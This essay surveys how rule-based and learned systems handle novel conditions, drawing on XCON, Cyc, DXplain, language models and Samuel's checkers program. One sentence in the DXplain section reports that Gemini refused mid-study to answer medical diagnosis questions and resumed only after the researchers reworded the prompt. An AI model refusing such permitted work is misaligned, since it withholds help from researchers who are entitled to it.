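# Learned and Designed Systems Facing New Conditions and Unanticipated Tasks

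## What learned, designed and novel mean

Machines that act without step-by-step supervision get their behaviour from two sources. People write some of it as rules, equations or procedures. The rest comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a system until its outputs fit a collection of examples or its results in practice improve. Tax software consists almost entirely of written rules, a modern speech recogniser relies mostly on training, and a self-driving car combines the two. Researchers have argued for decades about which source works better when the world differs from what a machine's makers expected, and about whether training can produce abilities that nobody planned.

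Whether learned or designed systems cope better has no one-word answer, partly because "cope better" doesn't specify what has to keep working, or under what conditions. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) defines robustness as a specified property of a specified system staying the same under a specified set of disturbances. A claim that leaves out any of these can't be tested. A system can also hold up in one respect and break in another. For example, a network that runs very efficiently, with no spare capacity, may fail as soon as one component does.

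It is also hard to compare systems fairly. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that builders can give a system almost any level of skill at a task by writing in enough prior knowledge or supplying enough training data. A high score may then reflect what the builders put in, and it is weak evidence of how the system would do on other tasks.

### Designed, learned and hybrid systems

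A *designed system* behaves according to rules, equations or procedures that people wrote. A *learned system* gets its behaviour mainly from training on data or from practice. A *hybrid system* combines learned and designed parts, for instance a trained network inside a hand-written search. The three categories are regions on a scale, and a system's place on it depends on who determined its objective, structure, knowledge and data.

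Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, sits near the designed end. Sutton noted in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that learning had little part in it. Michael Nielsen adds that it used expert chess knowledge as well as massive search. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, sits near the learned end. Dr. Fill, a crossword program, is between them. It combined neural networks with older, hand-written methods and some knowledge specific to crosswords, according to *Does it appear “building in how we think” works*, from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University. In 2021 Dr. Fill became the first program to finish ahead of every human in the American Crossword Puzzle Tournament, winning on speed although it made more mistakes than the human champions.

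| | Deep Blue | GPT-3 | Dr. Fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | People: win at chess | People: predict the next piece of text | People: fill the grid correctly and fast |
| Structure | People: a search program on special hardware | People: a network with 175 billion adjustable numbers | People: networks joined to a classical solver |
| Knowledge | Mostly people | Training | Both |
| Data | Minor role | Text that people collected | Examples that people collected, for the learned part |

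People chose the objective and structure of all three machines. The machines differ mainly in where their knowledge came from, which affects how they can be tested. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, uses the example of automatic braking. With hand-written software, the designer decides in advance how the car will respond to its radar, and a reviewer can check the code. A learned system makes those decisions during use, after testing has ended. However, it can use the full sensor data available at that moment, which the designer never had.

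Researchers have long disagreed about how much knowledge people should write into a system. Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that hand-written knowledge helps at first but later holds a project back. Methods that can use more computation eventually overtake it, and he named search and learning as the two that seem to scale without limit. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that the human contribution had merely moved. People design the front end of an image-recognition network so that it can find an object anywhere in the frame, and they add more knowledge when they choose and label the training images. One network read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit, which Brooks blamed on a lack of built-in knowledge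 about how pixel values relate to an object's real colour. In 2021 the AI100 panel called both extremes straw men; it also suggested that the dominance of deep learning might be ending, which has not happened. Sutton has the stronger case about the direction those fields took, and Brooks about how much people still contribute. Neither was mainly discussing novelty, however. Sutton's winning methods also include search, which people wrote by hand in Deep Blue, so the success of computation over chess knowledge does not show that learned systems beat designed ones.

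### What counts as novel

A *novel condition* is a circumstance outside what the designers assumed or the training data covered, which a system meets while doing its intended job. For example, a car designed only for dry roads may have to brake on ice. An *unanticipated task* is a job that the makers neither specified nor trained the system to do, such as when someone asks a text predictor to plan a delivery route and no one had prepared it for any such task. A program that beats its author at checkers faces neither, because winning at checkers was its job and the rules stayed the same.

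A condition can be new to a system's designers but not to its training data, or the reverse. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, count a condition as novel if it violates the designer's assumptions or falls outside the training data. Engineers may know that roads get wet but have recordings only of stops on dry roads, so rain is new to the data but not to the engineers. Conversely, large collections of internet text contain questions, formats and whole trades that nobody on the development team thought about. A model that succeeds at one of these may surprise its developers even though its training data contained many examples.

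Researchers call the range and relative frequency of situations in a system's training data or practice the *training distribution*. An input is *out of distribution* when it is unlike anything that was likely under the training distribution. A situation is novel for a designed system only when it violates an assumption someone made. A learned system also depends on such assumptions, because people chose its inputs and structure, but it is limited by its data as well.

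### Four ways to respond

*Resilience* means that a system keeps performing well without changing, because its method never depended on the conditions that changed. A thermostat keeps a room warm whether the cold comes from a frost or an open window, because it reacts to temperature regardless of the cause. *Adaptation* means that performance recovers because the system changes its own model or behaviour during use. Both can work, and a test that only compares scores before and after the conditions change may not distinguish between them.

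*Fallback* means that a system stops, hands over control, or asks a person when it detects a situation it can't handle. This requires reliable detection and a safe option to fall back on. Lohn observes that driver-assistance software can return control to the driver, but that this option becomes less available as automation increases. A camera system that detects that it has become unreliable might still hand over to radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

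In *maintainer repair*, people restore a system's performance by writing new rules, retraining it, or restricting where it may operate. Holder and colleagues place the usual practice with self-driving cars in this category. A fleet collects data, developers retrain the model, and every car receives the new version, so the fleet improves without any individual car adapting.

*Brittleness* is good performance inside known limits and abrupt failure outside them. Critics first applied the word to hand-written systems and now often apply it to neural networks, but Lohn disputed both parts of this description for the networks he examined. Even on familiar kinds of images, the best classifiers of 2020 failed more than once in a hundred uses, far too often for safety-critical equipment, and their accuracy declined gradually as the images grew stranger. The AI100 panel, by contrast, described an object-recognition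 system that mistook a bus for a banana when a single pixel was changed. The findings are compatible because Lohn measured what happens on average as inputs drift, while an adversary searches for the worst possible change.

### A worked example: stopping a car

If the brakes hold the tyres at the limit of their grip, friction does an amount of work μmgd over a distance d, and this has to equal the car's energy of motion, ½mv². The mass cancels, which leaves

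d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed in metres per second, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g is 9.81 m/s². The formula leaves out the driver's reaction time. Assume μ = 0.7 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one.

| Speed | True distance, dry | Straight line fitted to 20 and 60 km/h | True distance, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2.2 m | 2.2 m | 3.9 m |
| 60 km/h | 20.2 m | 20.2 m | 35.4 m |
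| 120 km/h | 80.9 m | about 47 m | 141.6 m |

The straight line is a very simple learned system. Its data are two stops on a dry road, and it matches both exactly. At 120 km/h its prediction is about 34 m short, and a car that began braking at the predicted distance from an obstacle would hit it at more than 75 km/h. The formula gives the right answer for 120 km/h without data from a stop at that speed, because the same physics holds at that speed too.

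When it rains, the car needs 35.4 m to stop from 60 km/h. The formula still gives 20.2 m because it assumes that grip stays at 0.7, and nothing in the calculation shows the error. The line also gives 20.2 m. It has a further weakness at high speed, where its assumption that every extra kilometre per hour adds the same distance no longer holds.

Few engineers would choose a straight line for this job, so a neural network is a better comparison. It can follow the curve between 20 and 60 km/h. But Xu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that the predictions of the common type, built from ReLU units (which output zero for a negative input and otherwise pass the input through), become linear almost immediately outside the data. A network that continued with the true curve's slope at 60 km/h would predict 60.7 m at 120 km/h, which is closer than the straight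 line's 47 m but still 20 m too low.

Smoother units do not fix this. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network of GELU units, which are common in language models, on the function x² between −3 and 3. At x = 200 the network output about 1,100 instead of 40,000. It produces a wrong answer like this as readily as a correct one. Not all networks extrapolate in a straight line, however. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments in which large networks, given inputs far from their training data, drift towards a constant near the best single guess for the training set, which would be even worse for a braking system.

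The learner can extrapolate correctly if it is given the right feature. With v² as the input instead of v, a single dry stop at 60 km/h determines the one unknown coefficient, and the fit gives 80.9 m at 120 km/h. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions well, though four-layer versions failed. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), a survey, also credits networks built on polynomials with the capacity to extrapolate curves. Someone has to know or find out that the problem needs squaring. *Extrapolating from neural network models* (2020), which works through a parabola, notes that finding the most relevant feature is not easy, and Xu and colleagues say it takes domain knowledge or an extensive search over models. When a person supplies the square, the learner moves some way towards the hybrid part of the scale.

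The formula can also be corrected, because someone measured its μ on a road and the car could measure it again. One wet stop from 60 km/h that takes 35.4 m gives μ = v²/(2gd) = 0.4. With this one learned number, the formula has adapted and is right for wet roads at every speed. A learned model with a road-wetness sensor and plenty of recorded wet stops could also be right for wet roads within the range of recorded speeds, and it might pick up effects that the formula ignores, such as worn tyres.

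### What theory can promise

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how far a classifier's error can rise when it moves from the *source* conditions, where it was trained, to new *target* conditions. Their example is a spam filter trained on many people's mail and then given to a new user. For every classifier h in a family H, with probability at least 1 − δ,

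ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d̂ + 4√[(2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ

- ε_T(h) is the share of target cases that h gets wrong, and ε_S(h) is the same share in the source.
- d̂ measures how different the inputs look. Take two classifiers from the family and count how often they disagree on a sample of source inputs, then on a sample of target inputs. The largest gap between those rates, over all pairs, is ½d̂. It requires no correct answers from the target, only inputs.
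- The square-root term pays for estimating d̂ from m inputs on each side. V, the VC dimension, expresses how flexible the family is. With V = 10 and δ = 0.05 the term is 0.57 for ten thousand inputs a side, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless, and 0.07 for a million.
- λ is the source error plus the target error of the single classifier that does best on both together. If nothing in the family suits both, λ is large and training on the source alone offers little hope.

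Braking fits this scheme if a classifier must predict, yes or no, whether a car at a given speed will stop within 30 m. The correct answer is yes up to 73 km/h on the dry road, but only up to 55 km/h on the wet road. Suppose the classifier uses only speed and has the dry threshold exactly right, drivers do not slow down in rain, and a fifth of all stops begin between 55 and 73 km/h. The source error is zero, and the true divergence is also zero because the inputs have not changed. But λ is 0.2, because any answer for those speeds is wrong on one surface or the other. The classifier's error rate on the wet road is also 0.2. Detecting this error requires some wet stops with known outcomes, because monitoring speeds alone cannot reveal it.

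A move from town speeds to motorway speeds on a dry road has the opposite profile. One rule is right for both, so λ is zero, but the inputs hardly overlap, so ½d̂ can reach its maximum of 1. With a bound that high, a classifier may fail at motorway speeds but won't necessarily do so. The bound is high because data from town speeds can't distinguish the correct classifier from one that always answers yes, since neither makes any errors up to 60 km/h. The inequality applies to every classifier in the family, including one whose threshold an engineer calculated by hand.

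*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) remarks that people often use the *no-free-lunch theorems* to argue that no general-purpose learner can exist. In the best-known version, David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if every possible yes-or-no labelling of the world has equal weight, every learner averages 50 per cent on cases it has not seen. For example, three unseen cases have eight possible labellings. Each labelling has an opposite that flips every label, and any prediction gets a total of three cases right across the two, so it averages one and a half. Training data cannot help, because under equal weighting the seen cases carry no information about the unseen ones.

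In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes the equal weighting of problems as a mathematical tool, not a claim that all problems are equally likely in the world. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it suits the problems it meets. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real problems have a good deal in common. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given data set. Nearly all random data sets score close to the maximum, while real ones score far lower. They also rearranged tables of advertising clicks and airline delays into images and fed them to networks designed for vision. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones, so one learner can work in many fields.

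Wolpert's caution still holds despite this evidence, because knowing that the world is not uniform is not enough to identify which algorithm suits it. The theorems give no reason to prefer written rules either. Under them, a fixed formula counts as a learner that ignores its data, and it averages 50 per cent like the rest. The theorems also concern whole learning problems, which Goldblum and colleagues distinguish from the out-of-distribution inputs that a system receives in use.

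Carlson and Doyle's *Highly optimized tolerance* gives a more concrete reason to expect trouble. One of its models amounts to a forest on a grid, where a spark that lands on a tree burns every tree connected to it. A planner who wants as much standing timber as possible, and who knows where sparks usually fall, puts firebreaks there and plants densely everywhere else. Ordinary sparks then do little damage, but a spark in an unexpected place or a single gap in a firebreak can lead to the loss of a huge connected stand. The sequel, *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), found that even small amounts of design produce this effect. Carlson and Doyle apply the idea to natural selection as well as to engineering. Training also optimises a system against the usual disturbances, so a learned system may well have the same hidden weakness, although a grid of trees is very different from a neural network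 and cannot show how severe that weakness would be.

Alderson and Doyle call such systems "robust yet fragile", and one of their cases is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. The rocket had two flight computers, a sound defence against a hardware fault, but both ran the same software. Shortly after launch, code left over from the Ariane 4, which was not needed in that phase of the flight, crashed the primary computer. Control switched to the backup, which had failed moments earlier for the same reason.

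## Rule-based expert systems: XCON, Cyc and DXplain

An *expert system* is a program that applies written knowledge of a narrow field to problems that normally need a specialist. In the 1970s and 1980s, most of that knowledge was if-then rules, which programmers drew from interviews with specialists. Expert systems are therefore near the designed end of the scale, and critics called them brittle from early on. This section starts with XCON, which configured computers for their manufacturer, because its builders counted the rules, the errors and the repairs.

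### How XCON configured a computer

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX-11/780 computer as separate parts. A typical order contained about 90 components, including memory, disk drives, cabinets and cables, and someone had to check that nothing was missing and work out where each part went. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that DEC had already failed three times to automate this with conventional programs, partly because engineers found those programs hard to change as they learned more about the task. In 1978 the company began a joint project with John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. His early reports call the resulting program R1, and DEC used it under the name XCON.

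McDermott (1980), in *R1*, describes three stores of information:

- A database described the 420 components that DEC supported for the VAX. Each entry had about eight properties, such as voltage, size and the type of controller required.
- *Production rules* held the knowledge of how to put components together. There were 772 of them, of which 480 concerned configuration and the rest did general work such as counting and printing.
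- *Working memory* was empty at the start of an order. It filled up with facts about the components, the arrangement so far and the current subtask.

One rule dealt with the unibus adaptor, which connects the computer to a group of slower devices. If the current subtask was assigning power supplies, a unibus adaptor was in a cabinet with room for a power supply, and a power supply was available but an H7101 regulator was not, the rule added an H7101 regulator to the order.

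In each cycle, XCON compared its rules with working memory, chose one whose conditions were all true and carried out its action. When several rules applied, a rule took precedence over another if it used all the same facts and more, on the assumption that its author had meant it for a special case. The action changed working memory, so different rules could apply in the next cycle. This is *forward chaining*, reasoning from known facts towards a result. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the same period, chained backwards, from a possible infection to the patient data that would support it.

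McDermott printed a trace of an order with 142 components, which took 1,591 cycles and about five minutes of computer time:

| Cycle | What the program was doing |
|---|---|
| 3 | Splitting packaged items into their components |
| 67 | Checking that voltages and frequencies matched |
| 240 | Placing unibus adaptors in the main cabinet |
| 248 | Assigning power supplies to them |
| 417 | Working out the best sequence for the unibus modules |
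| 462 | Starting to fill boxes with those modules |
| 769 | Accepting the arrangement |
| 974 | Computing cable lengths |
| 1248 | Starting to print the diagrams for the technician |

The program added five components to this order, including an H7101 regulator. The order had ten disk drives of one type, counting those inside the packaged system, but one controller can serve only eight. The program left two drives unconnected and, as a fallback, printed a warning that the customer might have forgotten a controller, leaving the decision to a person.

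### New orders and new components

In October and November 1979 six experts checked the program's output for 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each, and found 12 pieces of wrong knowledge. After McDermott's team corrected the rules, the program configured all 50 correctly, but this is weak evidence because the corrections came from those same orders. Experts also examined more than 300 later orders, which are a better test, and found that about 97 per cent (all but nine) had acceptable configurations. Bobrow and colleagues report that by 1986 XCON was configuring over 97 per cent of the VAX-11 orders that DEC received. They describe the financial benefit as significant but give no amount. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page from Middlesex University, puts the benefit at $25 million a year and the number of orders processed by 1986 at 80,000.

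Customers combined components in far more ways than anyone could list, and XCON handled combinations that its builders had never seen. The smallest of 20 sample orders had 54 components and the largest had 142. An average order used 44 per cent of the rules. Nearly a third of the rules applied in all 20 orders, and another third in none. XCON could handle unfamiliar combinations because each rule referred to a few local facts, such as whether a cabinet had room, and never to the order as a whole. McDermott also arranged the subtasks so that the facts needed for each decision were available when it had to be made. The main exception was packing modules onto the unibus, where the program sometimes had to try several arrangements.

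These orders were new but fit the designers' assumptions, since every component was in the database and the rules covered the ways of connecting it. A disk drive that DEC had just released fell outside those assumptions. Without a database entry, the program lacked the drive's voltage, size and controller type and had no way to work them out. DEC's staff had to write the description and sometimes new rules. McDermott mentions that the company set up procedures for this when it put the program into regular use.

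Known components caused trouble too. McDermott spent several days with DEC's specialists, read two manuals and wrote a first version with fewer than 200 configuration rules. It handled the simplest orders but made many mistakes on complex ones, although the specialists had assured him that he had all the relevant knowledge. They were bad at listing exceptions in advance, but once they saw a wrong configuration, they could explain what was wrong, and the missing condition usually seemed obvious. Over the next four months, their corrections almost tripled the program's configuration knowledge. Errors on real orders thus served some of the purpose that training data serves for a learned system, except that McDermott had to draw the lesson from each error and write it down.

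### Why repair became harder

XCON had about 3,500 rules by 1986. Bobrow and colleagues estimated the effort at more than 50 person-years and sorted the added rules by purpose. About 35 per cent dealt with new types of computer, and 15 per cent extended the program to tasks such as laying out racks on the floor. The largest share, the remaining half, refined knowledge that the program already had in some form, even though its field was small and well understood.

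*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

In 1980 McDermott found XCON's rules easy to repair. He located the faulty rule, asked a specialist what should have happened, and either added a condition or split the rule in two. Side effects were rare and usually stayed within one subtask, which had about eight rules on average. But the rules interacted only through working memory, so an edit to one rule could change which other rules applied later, and a reader could not see this from the edited rule alone.

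The precedence given to special cases made this worse. Suppose one engineer copies the regulator rule and adds a condition for a new model of computer, while another copies it and adds a condition for a different mains voltage. Each version takes precedence over the original. When a customer orders the new model with the different voltage, both versions apply, but neither takes precedence over the other because neither uses all the facts the other does. The system then chooses between them by a tie-breaking method that neither engineer was thinking about. Eight rules can form 28 such pairs and 16 rules can form 120, so the number of pairs to check grows faster than the number of rules. Bobrow and colleagues confirm that DEC sometimes had to redesign a whole set of rules because of interactions with earlier ones.

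A later XCON rule, printed in near-English in a University of Auckland text, has another weakness. One of its conditions is that the computer is *not* a VAX-11/780, 11/782, 11/785, 8650 or 8600. Any new model DEC launched would meet this condition automatically, whether or not the rule suited it, so someone had to remember that the list existed. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor identify a related problem in large rule-based systems, where the purpose of a rule is usually not well specified, which makes the rule hard to understand and modify.

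DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier, and began rewriting XCON in it. In *Configuration Expert Systems*, Neumann analysed XCON and three other configuration programs and concluded that the task needed an architecture very different from conventional rules. A better language could make each change easier, but people would still have to describe every new product. Bobrow and colleagues judged that XCON's benefits to DEC outweighed its high maintenance costs.

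### Cyc: more knowledge as a cure for brittleness

Bobrow and colleagues observed that expert systems often contain no statement of the limits of their knowledge. MYCIN had rules connecting symptoms with diseases, but no model of the body or of how diseases cause symptoms. If a clerk typed a patient's weight of 150 into the age field, nothing in such rules would show that the age was impossible.

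Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher known for programs that searched for new mathematical concepts, thought that expert systems lacked common sense. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named two obstacles to building large software: brittleness on problems the builders had not foreseen, and the amount of labour required. They considered machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding as possible solutions, but thought decades of work had shown that all three were hard to scale up without a large base of knowledge about the real world. People would therefore have to write that base first, and Lenat had begun the Cyc project in 1984 to do so.

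John Holland, the computer scientist who introduced genetic algorithms, gave a similar diagnosis in his 1986 chapter *Escaping Brittleness*. He wrote that expert systems worked only in narrow areas and that people had to step in after even slight shifts, but his remedy was learning. In his *classifier systems*, if-then rules competed, rules that led to rewards gained strength, and the program bred new rules from the strong ones. Lenat and Holland therefore disagreed about whether knowledge or learning had to come first.

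Lenat planned for a program to carry on when a case fell outside its specialised rules. It would draw on general knowledge about people, objects and events, and might still reach a sensible answer.

General rules can cover cases that nobody wrote down. For example, a knowledge base might list 10,000 groups of animals and plants and record which groups belong to which. Stating separately that no mouse is a moose, and so on for every pair, could take about 50 million statements. A single rule can replace them by treating two groups as having no members in common unless the knowledge base places one inside the other. But the rule depends on those records being complete. If nobody has entered that mice are rodents, the rule implies that no mouse is a rodent. An omission in general knowledge can therefore cause the same kind of confident error that general knowledge was meant to prevent.

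Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, estimated that the project had taken 100 person-years so far. His staff had written about a million common-sense statements by hand, covering some 100,000 concepts, and Cyc had inferred millions more. The project continued for decades, and Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes later totals from an essay by Yuxi Liu of about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat had predicted that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would begin to learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments.

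In *Cyc* (2025), Liu concluded that the project had failed and that there was no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence. Drawing on archives, Liu found that Lenat had repeatedly announced a breakthrough that did not come. Cyc's known commercial uses relied on standard methods for expert systems, data integration and information retrieval, much like products from IBM or Oracle. Cyc never appeared on public benchmarks.

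One of those commercial projects gives a rare view of Cyc in a new field. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", a heart operation, and the system was meant to show its reasoning for each match. People first had to build a new interface and add information to the knowledge base, as DEC's staff did for each new disk drive, though Cyc's three decades of general knowledge may have shortened the work.

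Cyc's defenders have mostly praised its ideas rather than its results. Marcus (2023), in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, quotes a researcher whose group had used Cyc's way of representing knowledge for decades. The researcher considered Cyc the most expressive knowledge base in existence, able to capture more of the range of human thought than the billion-fact databases now common in industry, and thought the field should learn from it. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world but doubted that logic alone was the right way to encode and use it. Both tributes appeared before Liu's essay, so neither answers it directly. Cyc's owner, Cycorp, can also point to years of income from customers.

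Liu has the stronger argument about general intelligence. There is little evidence on the narrower question of whether Cyc made programs less brittle. A fair test would give an expert system problems its builders had not foreseen, once with Cyc's knowledge and once without it. Outsiders have no such results because Cyc was absent from public benchmarks. Lenat proposed Cyc as the cure for brittleness, so the lack of a demonstration after 40 years counts against his claim, though it does not disprove it.

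### DXplain against language models

Massachusetts General Hospital began developing DXplain, an expert system for medical diagnosis, in 1984 and still maintains it. People wrote more than 2,680 disease profiles and linked them to more than 6,100 findings, such as symptoms and test results. A doctor selects a patient's findings from a fixed vocabulary, and the program ranks the diseases that could explain them. It can also show which findings support each suggestion.

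*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with the versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, two general-purpose language models, available in early 2024. The test used 36 difficult cases based on real patients, which three medical centres had written more than 20 years earlier. As far as the researchers could establish, the cases had never been published, so the language models were unlikely to have been trained on them. The DXplain team had never used the cases to build its program.

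Six doctors from outside the DXplain team marked the findings in the cases, with three doctors reading each one. Two of the researchers, who did not know the diagnoses, took the findings that at least two doctors had marked, and translated them into DXplain's vocabulary. The researchers gave the language models each case as ordinary text and asked for at least 25 possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. They ran the cases with and without laboratory results and checked whether the correct diagnosis was among the first 25.

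| Cases with the correct diagnosis, out of 36 | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first 25, with laboratory results | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| In the first 25, without them | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| In the first 5, with laboratory results | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |
| In the first 5, without them | 10 (28%) | 7 (19%) | 10 (28%) |

DXplain did at least as well as the language models in every row, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With laboratory results, it found the diagnosis for three more patients than GPT-4 did. The table shows DXplain's results with all the findings that the doctors had agreed on. When the researchers entered only the findings that doctors considered relevant, as people do in practice, DXplain found 23 diagnoses with laboratory results, the same number as GPT-4.

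The comparison was uneven. Doctors turned each case into a list of findings for DXplain, while the language models had to work from the text. DXplain's developers had also spent 40 years on this one task, whereas no one had built GPT-4 or Gemini specifically for medicine. Feldman and colleagues work in the laboratory that develops DXplain. A study by Rutledge, which they cite, gave GPT-4 the same 36 cases and found the correct diagnosis among its first six answers 61 per cent of the time. In their own run, GPT-4 had it among the first five in only 36 per cent of cases. One extra answer is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the wording of the request or chance variation between runs may matter more than the difference between DXplain and GPT-4.

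The systems failed on different patients. If a case counts as solved when any version of it led to the correct diagnosis, DXplain solved 27 of the 36 cases, GPT-4 solved 24 and Gemini solved 22. The two language models together solved six of the nine cases that DXplain missed, so at least one system found the correct diagnosis in 33 cases. But a doctor using all three would have had to read up to 75 suggestions per patient.

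DXplain's knowledge base contained all 36 diseases, so its nine misses were not due to unknown illnesses. Feldman and colleagues could identify the causes of several. The profile of one blood disorder, cryoglobulinaemia, lacked a relevant antibody finding. In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, the patient had had chest pain for three weeks, and the program counted the long duration too heavily against the diagnosis. Where the findings were vague, it favoured common diseases over the rare one the patient had. A maintainer can correct a missing finding or a wrong weight by hand, as DEC's staff did with a faulty rule. The researchers had no comparable way to find out why a language model had missed a diagnosis. Partway through the cases, Gemini also replied that it was only a language model and could not answer. It resumed after the researchers reworded the first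 sentence of the request.

Newer models have probably overtaken DXplain, though the evidence is indirect. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, on established teaching cases and the charts of 76 emergency patients in Boston. According to M3 Global Research, a medical market-research firm, the model gave the correct diagnosis or a close equivalent about 80 per cent of the time, outperforming both specialist diagnostic software and the clinicians in the study. In *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, GPT-5 scored 22 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on a set of hard diagnostic questions. These studies used different cases, so they do not show how a current model would do on the 36 that Feldman and colleagues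 chose.

A third result, on the skill DXplain was built for, is less favourable to the newer models. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* covers an April 2026 study of 21 language models, including GPT-5, on 29 standard cases. All of them gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time, but they did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses that a doctor works from earlier on. Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning* adds that the high scores came when the models had all the relevant information about a patient. Feldman and colleagues checked only whether the correct diagnosis was on the list, not how good the whole list was, so the two studies don't show which kind of system would draw up the better list.

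Every disease in the 36 cases was already in DXplain's database, so the comparison tested new patients but not new diseases. DXplain cannot suggest an illness until someone writes a profile for it, just as XCON could not place a disk drive that had no entry. A language model can learn about a new illness through retraining or from a description in a doctor's request, without anyone encoding it as rules. Feldman and colleagues see the two kinds of system as complementary. In preliminary work, they have used a language model to pick out the findings in a patient's notes and translate them into DXplain's vocabulary. This would make the expert system a hybrid and automate the work that the six doctors did by hand.

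## Game-playing programs: Samuel's checkers, AlphaZero and KataGo

An old argument holds that every machine has the limits of DXplain and XCON. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, Ada Lovelace wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Games later became a favourite test of her claim because the author of a game program can play against it.

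### The argument and Turing's reply

To conclude from Lovelace's remark that a machine can never exceed its maker, one needs three premises:

1. A machine does only what its instructions determine.
2. People wrote the instructions.
3. People who write instructions already know everything that follows from them.

Alan Turing rejected the third premise in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated in a hurry or not at all. He thought the objection assumed that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Checkers is a good counterexample. Its rules fit on a page, but Samuel, an IBM engineer, estimated in the *IBM Journal* in 1959 that following every possible line of play would involve about 10^40 choices of moves.

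Turing also questioned the second premise. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, and expected that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

### Samuel's program learns checkers

Arthur Samuel had worked on machine learning in his spare time for some years. His checkers program looked ahead at least three moves, and further when captures were pending, then scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of terms. One term measured the balance of pieces, and others measured less obvious properties, such as how the pieces were spread about a diagonal of the board. The program picked the move that led to the highest score if the opponent always chose the reply that kept the score lowest.

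Samuel tried two ways of learning. The simpler one stored positions with their scores, so a later search could look them up and in effect extend further ahead. With about 53,000 positions in memory, the program played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings. Its middle game hardly improved, and Samuel rated it a "rather better-than-average novice".

The other method changed the weights. Two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha compared its first score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, the formula had undervalued the position, and Alpha shifted weight towards the terms that had counted in its favour. Beta kept its weights fixed for the whole game and took over Alpha's if Alpha won. After about three failures, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from settings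 where it had stopped improving. Besides the piece balance, the formula used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38, and the program kept replacing those that contributed least. Over the first 28 test games, at least 20 different terms carried the largest weight at some point, and two of them regained it with their signs reversed.

Samuel reported that after 8 or 10 hours of machine time, a program could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote it. He did not know the right weights in advance, or even which terms should count for a player and which against. But he wrote all 38 terms himself, because he found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. He also fixed the goal through the sign of the piece balance. If he had reversed it, the program would have played "give-away" checkers and learned to get better at losing its pieces.

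Samuel's program beat its author, but it was not a master. It later won a well-known game against the checkers player Robert Nealey. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* re-examined that game with Chinook, a much stronger program. Chinook's analysis showed that the game was a draw until Nealey blundered. Samuel's program then blundered badly too, but Nealey missed the chance to draw.

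### Wiener, Samuel and three ways to exceed a maker

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, used these checkers results in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, May 1960). He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He described the simplest game programs as rigid because they gave fixed weights to factors such as pieces won and mobility. If a program revised its weights from past games, tricks that had once beaten it would stop working. People who had played against programs that learned this way told him that the programs showed originality, both in unforeseen tactics and in how they weighted their strategy.

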